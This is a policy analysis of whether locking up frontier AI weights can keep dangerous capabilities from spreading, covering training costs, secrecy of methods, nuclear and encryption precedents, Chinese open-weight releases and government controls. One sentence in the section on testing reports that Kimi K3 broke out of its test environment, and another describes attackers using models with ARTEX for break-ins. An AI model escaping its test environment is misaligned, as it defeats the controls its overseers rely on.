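A group with $100,000 would have to wait about another 3.6 years to train its own equivalent of Kimi K3.1 Pro if training costs fall sixfold a year, or 5.9 years if they fall threefold. But it can use Kimi K3.1 Pro now, because Moonshot published the weights. The short lag matters to small groups mainly because some of the rich followers give their models away. If every follower kept its weights private, a small group would have to wait until it could afford to train its own model.

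### Whether the fall will slow down

The current rate of progress depends on a growing amount of research. Researchers can find each improvement only once, and Tadepalli thinks they have already used some of the easiest, such as removing duplicated text from training data and correcting the balance between a model's size and the amount of text it is trained on. Meanwhile, the staff of frontier laboratories has grown about 2.4-fold a year. Tadepalli's central estimate is that AI becomes about 2.1 times as efficient each time the total amount of research doubles.

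Cumulative AI research doubles quickly now because most of it is recent. If research effort stayed at its current level, the next doubling would take about 14 months, the one after it 28 months, and the one after that almost five years. A rough calculation from Tadepalli's figures suggests efficiency would then improve 11-fold over ten years, compared with about 10,000-fold if the current rate of improvement continued. If chips also improved 1.3-fold a year, training the equivalent of today's $1 billion model would still cost about $6.5 million after a decade, which is more than many small groups could pay.

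AI systems may supply the extra research effort. Tadepalli simulated a world with fixed numbers of chips and human researchers, in which AI takes over more and more of the research. Progress kept accelerating by itself in 49% of the simulations, although he warns that this share isn't a probability. The rate of efficiency gains was by far the largest source of uncertainty in the result, so researchers have a poor estimate of the number that most affects how long locking up weights would work.

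A shortage of computing power could also slow algorithmic progress. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports that the largest past advances took a lot of compute to develop and test. If that continues, the big laboratories will find most of the new methods, and their pace will depend on how fast they can add chips. A small group with a few chips would still benefit from any method that became public.

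### Where the cost might stop falling

Even perfect training methods would need some compute, because a model has to process what it learns. This minimum limits how cheap training can become, and nobody has calculated it.

The human brain can learn virology or programming, so it gives one clue to how much computation training might need. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), Joseph Carlsmith compared several ways to estimate the brain's computing, such as counting the signals that pass between nerve cells. Most gave between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, and he thought 10¹⁵ would more likely than not be enough. A 30-year-old has lived for about a billion seconds, so learning for that long would take between 10²² and 10²⁶ FLOP, or about 10²⁴ at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second.

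This estimate could be too low, because a baby's brain starts with a structure that evolution took hundreds of millions of years to find. Ajeya Cotra's Biological Anchors model, which uses the brain to forecast advanced AI, includes an estimate of about 10⁴¹ FLOP for all the computation done by nervous systems over that time. Repeating evolution is the worst case, though, and human engineers have already found useful designs with a tiny fraction of that computation.

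The brain figure could also be too high. A dangerous model doesn't need to walk, see or raise children, and nothing shows that the brain learns as efficiently as possible. Forecasts that start from the brain have underestimated progress in methods. According to Epoch AI, this may have made Cotra's original median of around 2050 for transformative AI more than a decade too late.

Another approach estimates how much training compute a model would need for its writing to be indistinguishable from an expert's. Developers have measured how prediction errors shrink as compute grows, and the approach extends that curve. In 2023, this gave about 10³⁵ FLOP for scientific papers. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* treats the result as an upper bound and adjusts its estimates towards lower values. Developers have since used vastly less compute to build models that worry them, so the bound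 gives almost no information about the minimum needed to train a dangerous model.

Specialized AI tools can be very cheap to train. Pilz and colleagues note that AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took only about 10²⁰ FLOP to train. At $3.50 per 10¹⁸ FLOP, that is about $350. They warn that similar tools could help someone design a biological weapon. The cost of compute is hardly an obstacle to training a tool of that size, and locking up the weights of large general models wouldn't prevent it.

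The range from the brain estimate covers everything from a hobbyist's budget to a large company's:

| Floor on training compute | Cost at 2026 rental prices | Cost ten years later, if chips improve 1.3-fold a year | Who could pay in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP | $35,000 | $2,500 | An individual |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | $3.5 million | $250,000 | A small firm or a criminal group |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | $350 million | $25 million | A large company or a state |

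These costs assume the best possible methods, which may take many years to develop. Even if training requires some minimum amount of compute, its price will keep falling as long as chips improve. If compute per dollar grows 1.3-fold a year, a run that costs $350 million would cost $1 million after 22 years, and at 1.5-fold after about 14 years. If the minimum is high, training would therefore remain a task for states and large companies until some time in the 2040s.

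The minimum compute needed to train a model with a given ability can't be higher than the least already used to train one. Kimi K3.1 Pro's main training run took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP by the rough estimate used here, so 10²⁶ FLOP is probably too high a minimum for its level of hacking ability. Nobody has shown how much compute it takes to train a model that reliably helps a novice produce a pathogen. If it takes close to 10²⁴ FLOP, a small firm could train one once it had the best methods.

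## Can the methods be kept secret as well?

Locking up a model's weights protects only that model. Anyone who learns how a company trained it can train another, so how soon outsiders catch up depends on the methods they know as well as the money they have.

Suppose again that a model cost $1 billion to train and a newcomer has $1 million. If the leading companies publish their improvements, and these cut the cost threefold a year, the newcomer can afford to train an equivalent model after 6.3 years. If the companies keep their improvements secret, and the methods known to outsiders cut the cost only twofold a year, the wait is ten years. At 1.5-fold a year, it is 17 years.

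One leak could undo much of the gain from secrecy. Suppose the leaders' methods improve threefold a year and public ones twofold, and an employee publishes all the leaders' methods in the fifth year. The newcomer's cost drops from $31 million to about $4 million, and the total wait shrinks from ten years to seven. Methods therefore have to stay secret for about as long as the weights do, and they are much harder to guard.

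### What there is to steal

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's work on weights to "algorithmic insights", meaning techniques and design know-how that materially improve an AI system. Some insights concern the main training run, such as the Transformer design or a rule for how much text to give a model of a given size. Others apply after that run, such as training a model on people's ratings of its answers. A third group makes a finished model cheaper to run or better at its work, for example by connecting it to a search engine. Weights, raw data and already public methods don't count.

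Some of the most valuable insights can be described briefly. Experts at a RAND workshop said that an idea like the Transformer's could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. The limit on outgoing data that protects weights at SL5 doesn't protect these insights. At 10 kilobytes per second, a large weights file would take years to send, but a ten-page description of a training method, about 30 kilobytes of text, would take three seconds. A training system with tens of thousands of lines of code is harder to steal, but the important ideas may not take up that much space.

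A company can keep its weights on a few servers, but its methods are in code on laptops, in chat messages, in slides for executives and in the memories of its researchers. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways to steal methods, 38 of which also apply to weights. Most of the other six require little technology. Someone can hire a former employee, get a researcher talking at a conference dinner, or read a researcher's screen over their shoulder. The experts rated former employees as a feasible route even for amateurs, and people who leave may not realise that what they know is secret. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, generally refuses to enforce contracts that stop people from joining a competitor.

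Methods can also leak through AI tools. A coding assistant that can read all of a company's code may suggest a restricted method to an employee who isn't allowed to see it.

### Five levels of protection for methods

The RAND team defines five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, for the same five classes of attacker as the levels for weights. A company first needs suitable protection for its weights, then adds the measures for insights.

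| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | Amateurs | Private test versions of AI models, monitoring of important computers |
| ISL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Teams share sensitive research only with people who need it; formal exit procedures for staff who leave |
| ISL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Separate compartments with their own confidentiality agreements; no personal devices for research |
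| ISL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | Separate encryption keys for each compartment; strict travel rules; staff must report relationships |
| ISL5 | The top operations of the most capable states | Isolated buildings, no remote work, living quarters on site, and no one working in two top compartments |

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate the levels with an imaginary researcher, Dr. Chen, who chooses training data and needs to know how it affects a secret training recipe. In a company with no compartments, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read. At ISL2, a team leader sends her a summary of the part she needs. At ISL5, she doesn't know who works on the recipe. Her request goes through administrators, two researchers write the summary, a security officer checks it, and staff carry it to her building on a disk.

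Each of these steps slows the company's own research, which often combines ideas from several teams. Experts differed in emphasis, but most accepted that the strictest measures were both necessary and very burdensome. RAND's team thinks that ordinary companies can probably reach ISL3, but that reaching ISL4 and ISL5 might require government help.

Methods are also harder than weights to keep secret over time. A company can encrypt a retired model and leave it in a vault, but its researchers use its methods every day and still know them when they leave. For leading companies competing with each other, an insight loses its value once someone finds a better one. But anyone trying to build a 2026-level model in 2036 can still use the methods of 2026.

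### Who could use a stolen method

A thief can use stolen weights immediately, but can use a stolen training method only with chips, data and engineers. The method can improve every model the thief trains afterwards. Most training methods would therefore help a rival company or a state far more than a terrorist group, unless the rival later published a model built with them.

Methods for improving a finished model, by contrast, cost little to apply, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that individuals could use them to strengthen models that anyone can download. A terrorist could do more harm with a secret way of prompting or fine-tuning an open model than with the recipe for a billion-dollar training run.

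### Whether there is a secret recipe

Some people doubt that the leading laboratories know anything worth stealing. In June 2026 Sayash Kapoor argued that there is no secret sauce for training advanced models, and that outsiders can infer a laboratory's plans from its job advertisements. He also thinks that rivals can learn from a public demonstration where to put their effort.

The spread of reasoning models is good evidence for his view. On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, a model trained to work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI hid the model's full reasoning and didn't publish the details of its training, but said it had used large-scale reinforcement learning. DeepSeek showed a similar model in November, and Google in December. On 20 January 2025, 130 days after OpenAI's release, DeepSeek published the weights of R1 and a paper explaining how it had trained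 the model. Within weeks, small research groups had reproduced the basic effect in much smaller models.

But DeepSeek was not a small group. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that it had spent about $1.6 billion on servers. The 130 days are also counted from OpenAI's demonstration, and OpenAI had probably begun the work much earlier, since Reuters reported on a related project called Q* in November 2023. Rivals quickly copied a result they had seen, but that doesn't show how long they would have taken to find it on their own.

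GPT-4 kept its lead for longer. OpenAI finished training it in August 2022, released it in March 2023, and withheld its size, data and training method. Rivals took about a year after the release to match it on standard tests. The first open-weight model to come close was Meta's largest Llama 3.1, released in July 2024. Some of that delay came from a shortage of chips rather than a lack of knowledge.

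Developers who have read the same papers also differ in practical skill. As noted earlier, some needed up to 61 times as much compute as others to reach the same capability. Part of the skill is knowing which ideas fail, and researchers seldom publish their failures.

These cases suggest that secret methods give a company a lead of months if it sells the resulting model, and perhaps a year or two if it shows the model to nobody. Both are far short of the decades needed to keep weights locked up permanently, although a company that kept finding new secrets could keep renewing its lead.

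### If AI does the research

Automated research could shorten these delays. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a missing method is one of 1,000 plausible ideas, and that testing each takes a researcher one week and $1,000 of compute. Testing them all would take one person about 20 years and $1 million of compute. If a rival's demonstration narrows the list to 50 ideas, the search takes about a year and $50,000. If AI agents can run the tests, that year may shrink to days, and compute becomes the main cost.

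The leaders would have the same agents and more chips to run them on, so they might discover new methods even faster than rivals rediscovered old ones. That would keep them ahead at the frontier, but it wouldn't stop rivals from reaching a fixed level of capability. The agents would also make weights and methods harder to guard separately. If a model is skilled at AI research, anyone who steals its weights also gets much of the know-how for training its successors.

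### What spies gave the Soviet Union

The United States tried to keep its method for building an atomic bomb secret, but the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949, four years after the first American test. OSTI's *Espionage and the Manhattan Project* (1995), a history from the US Department of Energy, describes the Soviet device as virtually identical in design to the one the United States had tested at the Trinity site.

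Several people had passed the design on. The physicists Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall and the machinist David Greenglass all worked at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, and none of them knew that the others were spying. Most of the Soviet Union's sources acted from political conviction rather than for money, and many volunteered. In 1944 a stranger walked into the Soviet consulate in New York, left a package of secret documents and was never identified.

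In 1942 the young Soviet physicist Georgii Flerov noticed that British and American papers on nuclear fission had suddenly stopped appearing. He took this as a sign of secret work and wrote to Stalin to warn him. An AI company that abruptly stopped publishing on a promising method might alert its rivals in the same way.

The spies still saved the Soviet Union less time than the copied design suggests. OSTI estimates that they saved 12 to 18 months or more. Gordon Dean, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission, estimated that Fuchs alone saved one to two years, according to the November 1950 newspaper report *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy*. *The Soviet Atomic Bomb* points out that the Soviet Union had strong nuclear physicists before the war. After 1945, its leaders gave the project priority for people and materials.

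Soviet scientists also had to redo much of the work. Igor Kurchatov, who led the project, couldn't tell his colleagues about the spying. He proposed promising lines of research at meetings, and the physicists investigated them independently (Carnegie Corporation of New York, 1995, summarising the historian David Holloway).

Dean said that only about 150 people in the United States knew how to make the bomb. If each of them had a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of leaking it, there would be a 14% chance of a leak in any year and a 95% chance within twenty years. With 1,000 people, a leak in the first year would be more likely than not. AI companies share their methods with many more people than have access to the weights, so these odds are a serious problem for any plan to keep the methods secret as well.

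The comparison probably understates how much a leaked AI method would help a rival. The Soviet Union needed uranium, reactors and several years of construction before it could use what it had learned. A company that already has a data centre could try a stolen training method the same week.

### The Nth Country Experiment

The United States also tested whether a bomb designer needed secret information. In May 1964 the nuclear weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, asked two young physicists, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to design a bomb from public information. Robert Selden joined them in 1965, and Pipkorn left in 1966. The laboratory called it the Nth Country Experiment because officials wanted to know how easily one more country could get the bomb.

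The physicists had new PhDs and no experience with weapons. They could use the library and request calculations, but the requests had to be in writing so that no expert's facial expression could give them a hint. They chose plutonium and a difficult design, partly because it was the more interesting problem, and thought they could have finished a simpler uranium bomb much sooner. They submitted their final design in December 1966, after about three person-years of work (Frank, 1967, *Summary Report of the Nth Country Experiment*). James Frank, the weapons designer who edited the report, later told them that the bomb would have made "a pretty impressive bang", comparable to Hiroshima (National Security Archive, 2025).

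The government declassified a censored version decades later. The historian Wellerstein (2012), in *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, summarises its message: essentially no secrets were left in designing nuclear weapons. Unlike the wartime scientists at Los Alamos, the physicists knew that a bomb was possible and could read twenty years of published work on explosives and reactors. Kapoor makes much the same argument about demonstrations.

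Livermore chose its people carefully, though. Frank said that all three ranked in the top quarter of American physics PhDs, and he doubted that just any three physicists would have succeeded. Senior weapons experts stood in for the staff who would have run their experiments. Nobody built the bomb, and the physicists saw no way to design a credible hydrogen bomb without a real test.

A small AI team can test a training method more easily than a nuclear weapons team can test a bomb, because a training run causes no explosion for anyone to detect. But a method that works in a small run may behave differently in a large one, so the team would still need a lot of chips to be sure it works at scale.

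### Skill that nobody writes down

Tacit knowledge is hard to write down, and people pick it up through practice and from colleagues. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argue that if countries stopped designing nuclear weapons and trained no new designers, the weapons would, in a limited sense, be uninvented. Anyone who wanted them back would have to reinvent them rather than copy them.

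MacKenzie and Spinardi give Los Alamos as one example. They wrote in The Independent that the physicist Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join the laboratory because designing the bomb would be too easy. Los Alamos eventually needed several thousand staff, many of them working on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated. Frank also thought that understanding was much harder to transfer than blueprints. The Nth Country physicists had produced a design, but most of the skill that MacKenzie and Spinardi describe goes into making a design work.

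Keeping thousands of chips working together through a long training run is a similar skill, and it probably accounts for part of the leaders' advantage. But the skill fades only if people stop practising it. A halt on training large models, such as the one MIRI proposes, might eventually have that effect. Locking up weights alone would not, because laboratories would keep training models and hiring people to do it.

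AI skill is also easier to write down than weapons-making skill, much of which engineers learn by hand and eye. AI engineers turn much of their skill into software that runs the same way for anyone who copies it and has suitable machines. If AI agents take over the work, even the judgement about what to try next may be stored in a file.

### Why nuclear controls rely on materials

The public record of the Nth Country Experiment shows that producing plutonium for a bomb is harder than designing one. Three people designed the bomb in three person-years. Producing the plutonium for it would have taken a reactor and processing plants costing about $60 million, plus about $10 million a year and several hundred staff to run them. The National Security Archive, a research institute at George Washington University, still considers access to such material the most significant barrier to getting a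 nuclear weapon.

The historian Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, lists some of what a country needs to build a bomb, including enriched uranium or plutonium, physicists, computing power, processing plants, money and a test site. Governments kept the designs classified, but non-proliferation didn't depend on their staying secret, because inspectors can count fuel rods even though they can't take away a physicist's knowledge.

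Advanced chips are the closest thing AI has to a physical bottleneck. Kapoor and Narayanan, in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, deny that AI has one. This is too strong a claim for 2026, but it may be true in 2036 if better methods keep reducing the number of chips needed.

Secrecy about methods could keep chip controls useful for longer. Suppose training a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips in 2026. The table shows how many chips of the same kind would be needed in 2036, depending on how fast the methods available to outsiders improve.

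| Yearly improvement in outsiders' methods | Chips needed in 2036 |
|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | About 1,700 |
| 2-fold | About 100 |
| 3-fold | About 2 |

Inspectors have a good chance of finding 1,700 chips and a poor chance of finding 100, and they would never find two. Whether chip controls still worked after ten years would therefore depend on whether secrecy could slow outsiders' progress from threefold to 1.5-fold a year. But that would mean keeping most new methods from outsiders for the whole decade, including those discovered by companies and universities that want to publish.

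### The failure of encryption controls

The American attempt to control encryption is a closer match in one way, because encryption is also a method that people can write down and copy. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British spy agency GCHQ, found a way for two people to exchange secret messages without first sharing a key, and the agency kept it secret. Three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology independently found the same method in 1977 and published it. It became known as RSA.

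The United States then tried to stop the method from spreading abroad in software. Its export rules classed strong encryption as a weapon, and it proposed that products include a way for the government to read messages. Protesters printed the RSA algorithm on T-shirts. In 1995 MIT Press published the source code of PGP, a popular encryption program, as a book, since the export rules didn't cover books. By 2000, after lawsuits and pressure from software companies, the government had dropped most of the restrictions.

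The controls had some effect, since for years American companies sold weaker encryption abroad than at home. But officials were trying to contain a method that was already public and that ordinary computers could run. Even before anything was published, the method had stayed secret for only four years before others discovered it too.

Anyone with a home computer could use the RSA encryption code that was printed on T-shirts, whereas a frontier AI training recipe would help only someone with a large data centre. This difference disappears as the compute needed for training falls.

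The government could also easily accept its retreat, because encryption mostly protects people. A government that lost control of a method for building a dangerous model would have stronger reasons to keep trying, but making people forget the method would be no easier.

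## Would every country and company able to build such models keep them locked?

As training gets cheaper and methods spread, more companies and governments will be able to build models as dangerous as the locked ones. Each will decide for itself whether to publish its weights.

### Why one publisher is enough

Anyone can use the strongest published model, so the most permissive producer determines what the public can do with AI. Suppose three companies are each about to finish a model that can help a novice attack a power grid, and would publish the weights in March, May and July. If the first keeps its weights private, the public gets the ability in May instead. If the second does too, the public gets it in July. The ability stays out of public hands only if all three hold back, however well a fourth company guards its own weights.

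This makes restraint hard to defend inside a company. Managers at the first company could fairly say that they would lose users to the second and delay attackers by only two months, and managers at the second could say the same about the third.

Attackers seem to look for the most permissive supplier. ARTEX, a program that a Chinese engineer published in July 2026, turns a goal typed in plain language into the steps of a break-in. It has no model of its own and works with Claude, GPT and several Chinese models. Freedom Bunker's *Chinese-Built AI Hacking Machine Lets Any Idiot Infiltrate Systems* (2026) reports that the FBI found that attackers who run ARTEX on their own machines mostly choose Chinese models. They favour DeepSeek's Flash models because these are capable, cheap and seldom refuse. The engineer took the program down in October, but by then users had copied it more than 12,000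 times.

### Who publishes strong weights, and why

Most of the strongest open-weight models in 2026 come from China. Z.ai published GLM-5.3 in August. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that before the release, the company ran security reviews and warned organizations about flaws in their systems. GLM-5.3 is probably the model that an American developer ranked with Claude Mythos Preview a month later. If so, Z.ai gave defenders a small head start, as Anthropic had done with Project Glasswing, and then let everyone download the model.

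Companies in several countries publish model weights, so restraint in China alone would not be enough. In China, Moonshot AI publishes the weights of its Kimi models, DeepSeek publishes its V4 family, and Xiaomi, better known for phones, publishes its MiMo models. Alibaba's Qwen models have more than 200,000 modified versions, according to Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory*. Mistral in France and Amazon in the United States also publish weights.

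Publishing weights suits a company slightly behind the leaders. Few foreign businesses would pay a little-known Chinese company for a closed model a bit worse than Claude, and many would worry about sending it their data. But these businesses will try a free model they can run on their own servers. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) credits openness with winning Chinese developers trust, users and a reputation abroad, at the cost of revenue.

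The strategy has worked. Chinese models made up 41% of downloads on Hugging Face over the year to August 2026. OpenRouter is a service that passes developers' requests to whichever model they choose. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) report in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* that Chinese open models went from under 2% of its traffic in late 2024 to about 61% of usage among the top models in 2026. OpenRouter's customers shop around on price, so these figures probably overstate Chinese open models' share of the whole market.

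The House Homeland Security Committee found that leading Chinese developers of free models run at heavy losses, with help from state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidized computing. Some have begun to seek payment through new licences that require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms.

The Chinese government has its own reasons to support open models. Its State Council, or cabinet, has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". Xi Jinping has proposed an open-source AI community for the BRICS countries, a group that includes Brazil, Russia, India and South Africa. The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) describes the aim as giving developing countries an alternative to expensive Western systems. A country whose hospitals and ministries run on a Chinese model such as Qwen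 is more likely to follow Chinese technical standards and less likely to join American sanctions.

### Signs that Chinese developers are closing up

Several Chinese companies became more cautious in the autumn of 2026. Alibaba unveiled its newest flagship Qwen model without publishing the weights, though it published those of a smaller one in December. Tencent reduced the hacking ability of its Hy4 model before releasing it in November, much as Moonshot did with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Ding and Anderson link these decisions to a government proposal to restrict exports of such technology. Alibaba may also have wanted to charge for its best model, which a company can do once it has nearly caught up.

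DeepSeek went furthest in writing. On 3 December it posted a policy that says when it would withhold weights. 观察者网's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026) describes how the policy covers hacking, chemical and biological weapons, large-scale manipulation and loss of control. DeepSeek would test any model it meant to publish without the filters that protect its online service, which is how a downloader would run it. In each area, the model gets one of three ratings:

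- **L1:** weaker than the strongest existing open model. DeepSeek may publish it after routine checks.
- **L2:** at least as strong as the best open model but below the frontier. DeepSeek must first compare the risk with a set of red lines.
- **L3:** level with the frontier or beyond it. DeepSeek may not publish unless that comparison shows a sufficient margin of safety.

The ratings depend on what other companies have released. Suppose the best open model scores 80 on a hacking test and the best closed model scores 95. A DeepSeek model that scores 96 would be L3. If the best open model scores 120 two years later, the DeepSeek model becomes L1, even though it is just as capable of breaking into a water plant. The rule makes sense for a single company, because withholding a model protects nobody once a stronger one is freely available. But if every company adopted it, each would wait for another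 to release first, and nothing would stay locked after that first release.

Outsiders would also have to trust DeepSeek's judgement. The company would keep its own record of the safety margin, and a committee of at least seven of its staff would oversee the policy, with outside experts taking part only by invitation. On 4 December 观察者网 noticed that the document had disappeared from DeepSeek's website, so it is unclear whether the policy still applies. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) notes that the company remains committed to open weights.

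On 16 October, two Chinese ministries published a draft that would add 40 technologies to the country's export-control list. According to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), 23 of them concern AI, including the weights of very large or highly ranked models. A Commerce Ministry spokesperson said one reason was the risk that "non-state actors" would attack critical infrastructure. Exporters must already register any technology on the list, but the proposed additions are not yet law.

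However, the draft exempts open-source technology that is already public and promises quick procedures, such as automatic licences, for other exports involving open-source AI. A company might therefore find it easier to release a powerful model publicly than to sell a closed one to a customer in Brazil. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is well above the draft's size threshold, within about three weeks of the announcement.

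The Chinese government could be much stricter about the release of model weights if it wanted to. Public AI services in China must already pass a security assessment before launch, and more than 700 models had completed the process by the end of 2025. Extending that assessment to models released for download would be a small legal step.

### What governments have tried

The United States tried to control weights first. In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration's Commerce Department issued a rule, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. It mostly concerned chips but also required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ FLOP. The rule exempted all published weights and any closed model less capable than the strongest open one.

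The second exemption followed the same reasoning as DeepSeek's policy. If foreigners can already download an equal model, stopping an American company from exporting its own achieves little. So the control on any ability would have ended once a developer anywhere published a model that had it. The threshold would also have become outdated. By the rough estimate used earlier, Kimi K3.1 Pro's main training run took about a fifth of 10²⁶ FLOP.

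Companies never had to comply. In May 2025, two days before the deadline, the Trump administration announced that it was withdrawing the rule.

The order of 12 June 2026, which barred foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, was the first export control on an AI model that a company had to obey. As many as 70% of the technical staff at leading American laboratories were born abroad, so such an order also bars many of a company's own engineers. The Commerce Department reversed the ban on Fable within three weeks.

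The order restricted who could use a service, and the weights stayed on Anthropic's servers throughout. It did not apply to other developers. The next day Z.ai released GLM-5.2 for anyone to download and advertised it as access without borders. Graylin and Rosenwasser see this as a response to the order, but Z.ai must have finished the model before the order was issued, so the order probably affected the advertising more than the release.

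In July, attention moved to Chinese models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions after saying officials were finding the watermarks of American models in many Chinese ones. Officials also considered banning American companies from using Chinese open models, which prompted the industry letter and Dario Amodei's statement. Others debated whether American developers should be allowed to publish their own most advanced weights.

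Banning the use of Chinese models or the release of American ones would not keep dangerous weights locked up. A ban on use might protect American companies from hidden faults in Chinese models, but a terrorist could still download those models. A ban on American releases would stop a few publishers, but Chinese ones could continue. A Just Security article argues that such a ban would not slow Chinese progress and would lead developers worldwide to use Chinese models instead.

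The US government had still not settled the matter in late November. The House committees' first recommendations are to build an American alternative to Chinese open models and to find out which models American companies are running.

### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The U.S. and Chinese governments began formal talks in September. After Xi's visit to Washington, they announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a direct channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which differ mainly in that the White House writes "Super Intelligence" where Beijing writes "AI".

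On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange good practice for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). After Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen, Bessent said they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

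On 20 November Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" for AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he gave no details of what the guardrails would cover or when they would start. A day earlier he had told Asian and Pacific leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation". He and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

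Nothing the two governments have announced would stop a company in either country from publishing weights. But they have a channel for incidents and a shared interest in testing, which is more than they had a year earlier.

### What an agreement would need

An agreement to keep dangerous weights locked would need a shared definition of danger, a test that governments can run before release, a way to check that holders are guarding their weights, and a penalty for leaving.

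Definitions exist, but most of them don't describe a fixed capability.

| Rule | What triggers control | Why the control lapses |
|---|---|---|
| American rule, January 2025 | At least 10²⁶ FLOP of training, and stronger than the best open model | Cheaper methods go under the threshold, and an open model catches up |
| Chinese draft, October 2026 | At least 2 trillion weights and training on "important data", or a place in the world's top ten | Newer models push the old one down the ranking, and smaller models can match it |
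| DeepSeek policy, December 2026 | As strong as the best open model, or as the frontier | Other companies publish something stronger |

Rules like these can slow the spread of each year's best models, but they allow any particular ability to be released after a few years. A lock meant to last decades would need a definition that doesn't change as other models improve, such as "can guide a novice through making a pathogen". One part of the Chinese proposal comes close to such a definition. As Ding and Anderson describe it, Beijing would ban exports of AI tools that can attack critical national infrastructure, government networks or military targets.

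Tests are the most advanced of the four. Companies, the UK's AI Security Institute and an American standards agency already run hacking tests, and the institute has tested a Chinese model, Kimi K3, which broke out of its test environment. Foreigners can easily test Kimi K3 because its weights are public. If Chinese companies kept their best models locked up, as the agreement would require, outsiders would need permission to test them. Biology is harder to test, because written tests are weak evidence about laboratory work, and participants in the one large trial of novices spent eight weeks in a laboratory.

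Nobody has a way to verify that a country or company is keeping its weights locked up. Nuclear inspectors can measure how much uranium enters and leaves a plant, and investigate if some is missing. But copying a file leaves the original intact, so finding the weights safe in a vault doesn't tell an inspector whether other copies exist. Inspectors could instead watch the chips, as MIRI's draft treaty proposes, or check the limits on outgoing data. But each company would worry that the inspectors were also learning its secrets for a rival.

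Inspectors are needed to check that a company is keeping a promise to prevent theft. A promise not to publish is much easier to check and hardly needs inspectors, because competitors will know within hours if a company puts a dangerous model online.

Existing penalties have not worked well so far. Z.ai has been on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts what American companies may sell it, and still published what American testers called the most capable open model for hacking. Restricting chips would hurt more, and Washington tightened its limits again in November, including on chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. But it already uses these limits to slow China down in general, so it can't use them to punish a broken promise unless it first offers to relax them.

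Penalties would also have to deter countries from publishing a dangerous model in the first place. After North Korea withdrew from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006, other countries could still use sanctions to limit how many bombs it built. If a country published a dangerous model, everyone would have access to it from the first day, and later sanctions would not take it back.

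### Whether rivals would keep the agreement

Suppose, to use invented figures, that publishing a certain model would bring a Chinese company $500 million in new business, and that free copies would cause an average of $20 billion of harm a year worldwide, $2 billion of it in China. If a French company would publish an equal model two months later anyway, the extra harm to China is about $330 million, and Beijing gains by letting its company go ahead. If everyone else would hold back for five years, the extra harm to China is $10 billion, and Beijing should stop the company.

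Keeping the weights locked can therefore be in a government's interest, but only if it expects other governments to do the same. The company suffers almost none of the harm and would publish the weights whether or not others did. An agreement would have to be between governments, and each would have to control its own companies.

Rival governments have cooperated before to limit the spread of a dangerous technology. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated the Non-Proliferation Treaty in the 1960s, while aiming nuclear missiles at each other, because neither wanted more countries to have the bomb. The American, Chinese and Russian leaders agreed in Shenzhen to talk about preventing its further spread, according to *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. A terrorist with a pathogen threatens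 Beijing as much as Washington, and Chinese officials have cited misuse by non-state actors as a reason for their own export controls.

Military competition could even help keep models locked, because a government that wants an advantage in hacking would rather keep its best model to itself than give it to its enemies. Charles Li, an analyst at the security company TeamT5, thinks Beijing increasingly sees AI hacking abilities as strategic assets that call for tighter export controls. If so, China might close its strongest models without a treaty, for reasons unrelated to terrorism.

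The same rivalry makes an agreement hard to trust, because Washington and Beijing would each suspect the other of using shared rules to hold it back. Trump says that "whoever wins SI wins". His officials blame Chinese models for cyberattacks, and Beijing calls American complaints about copying baseless.

Countries that want their own AI also make it harder to keep models locked. Graylin and Rosenwasser mention Singapore's national model and an open model from the city government of Rio de Janeiro, both built on Alibaba's Qwen. If Alibaba stopped publishing its models, these projects would lose their source of better ones. But they would keep the versions they already have, and other suppliers would have a reason to replace Alibaba.

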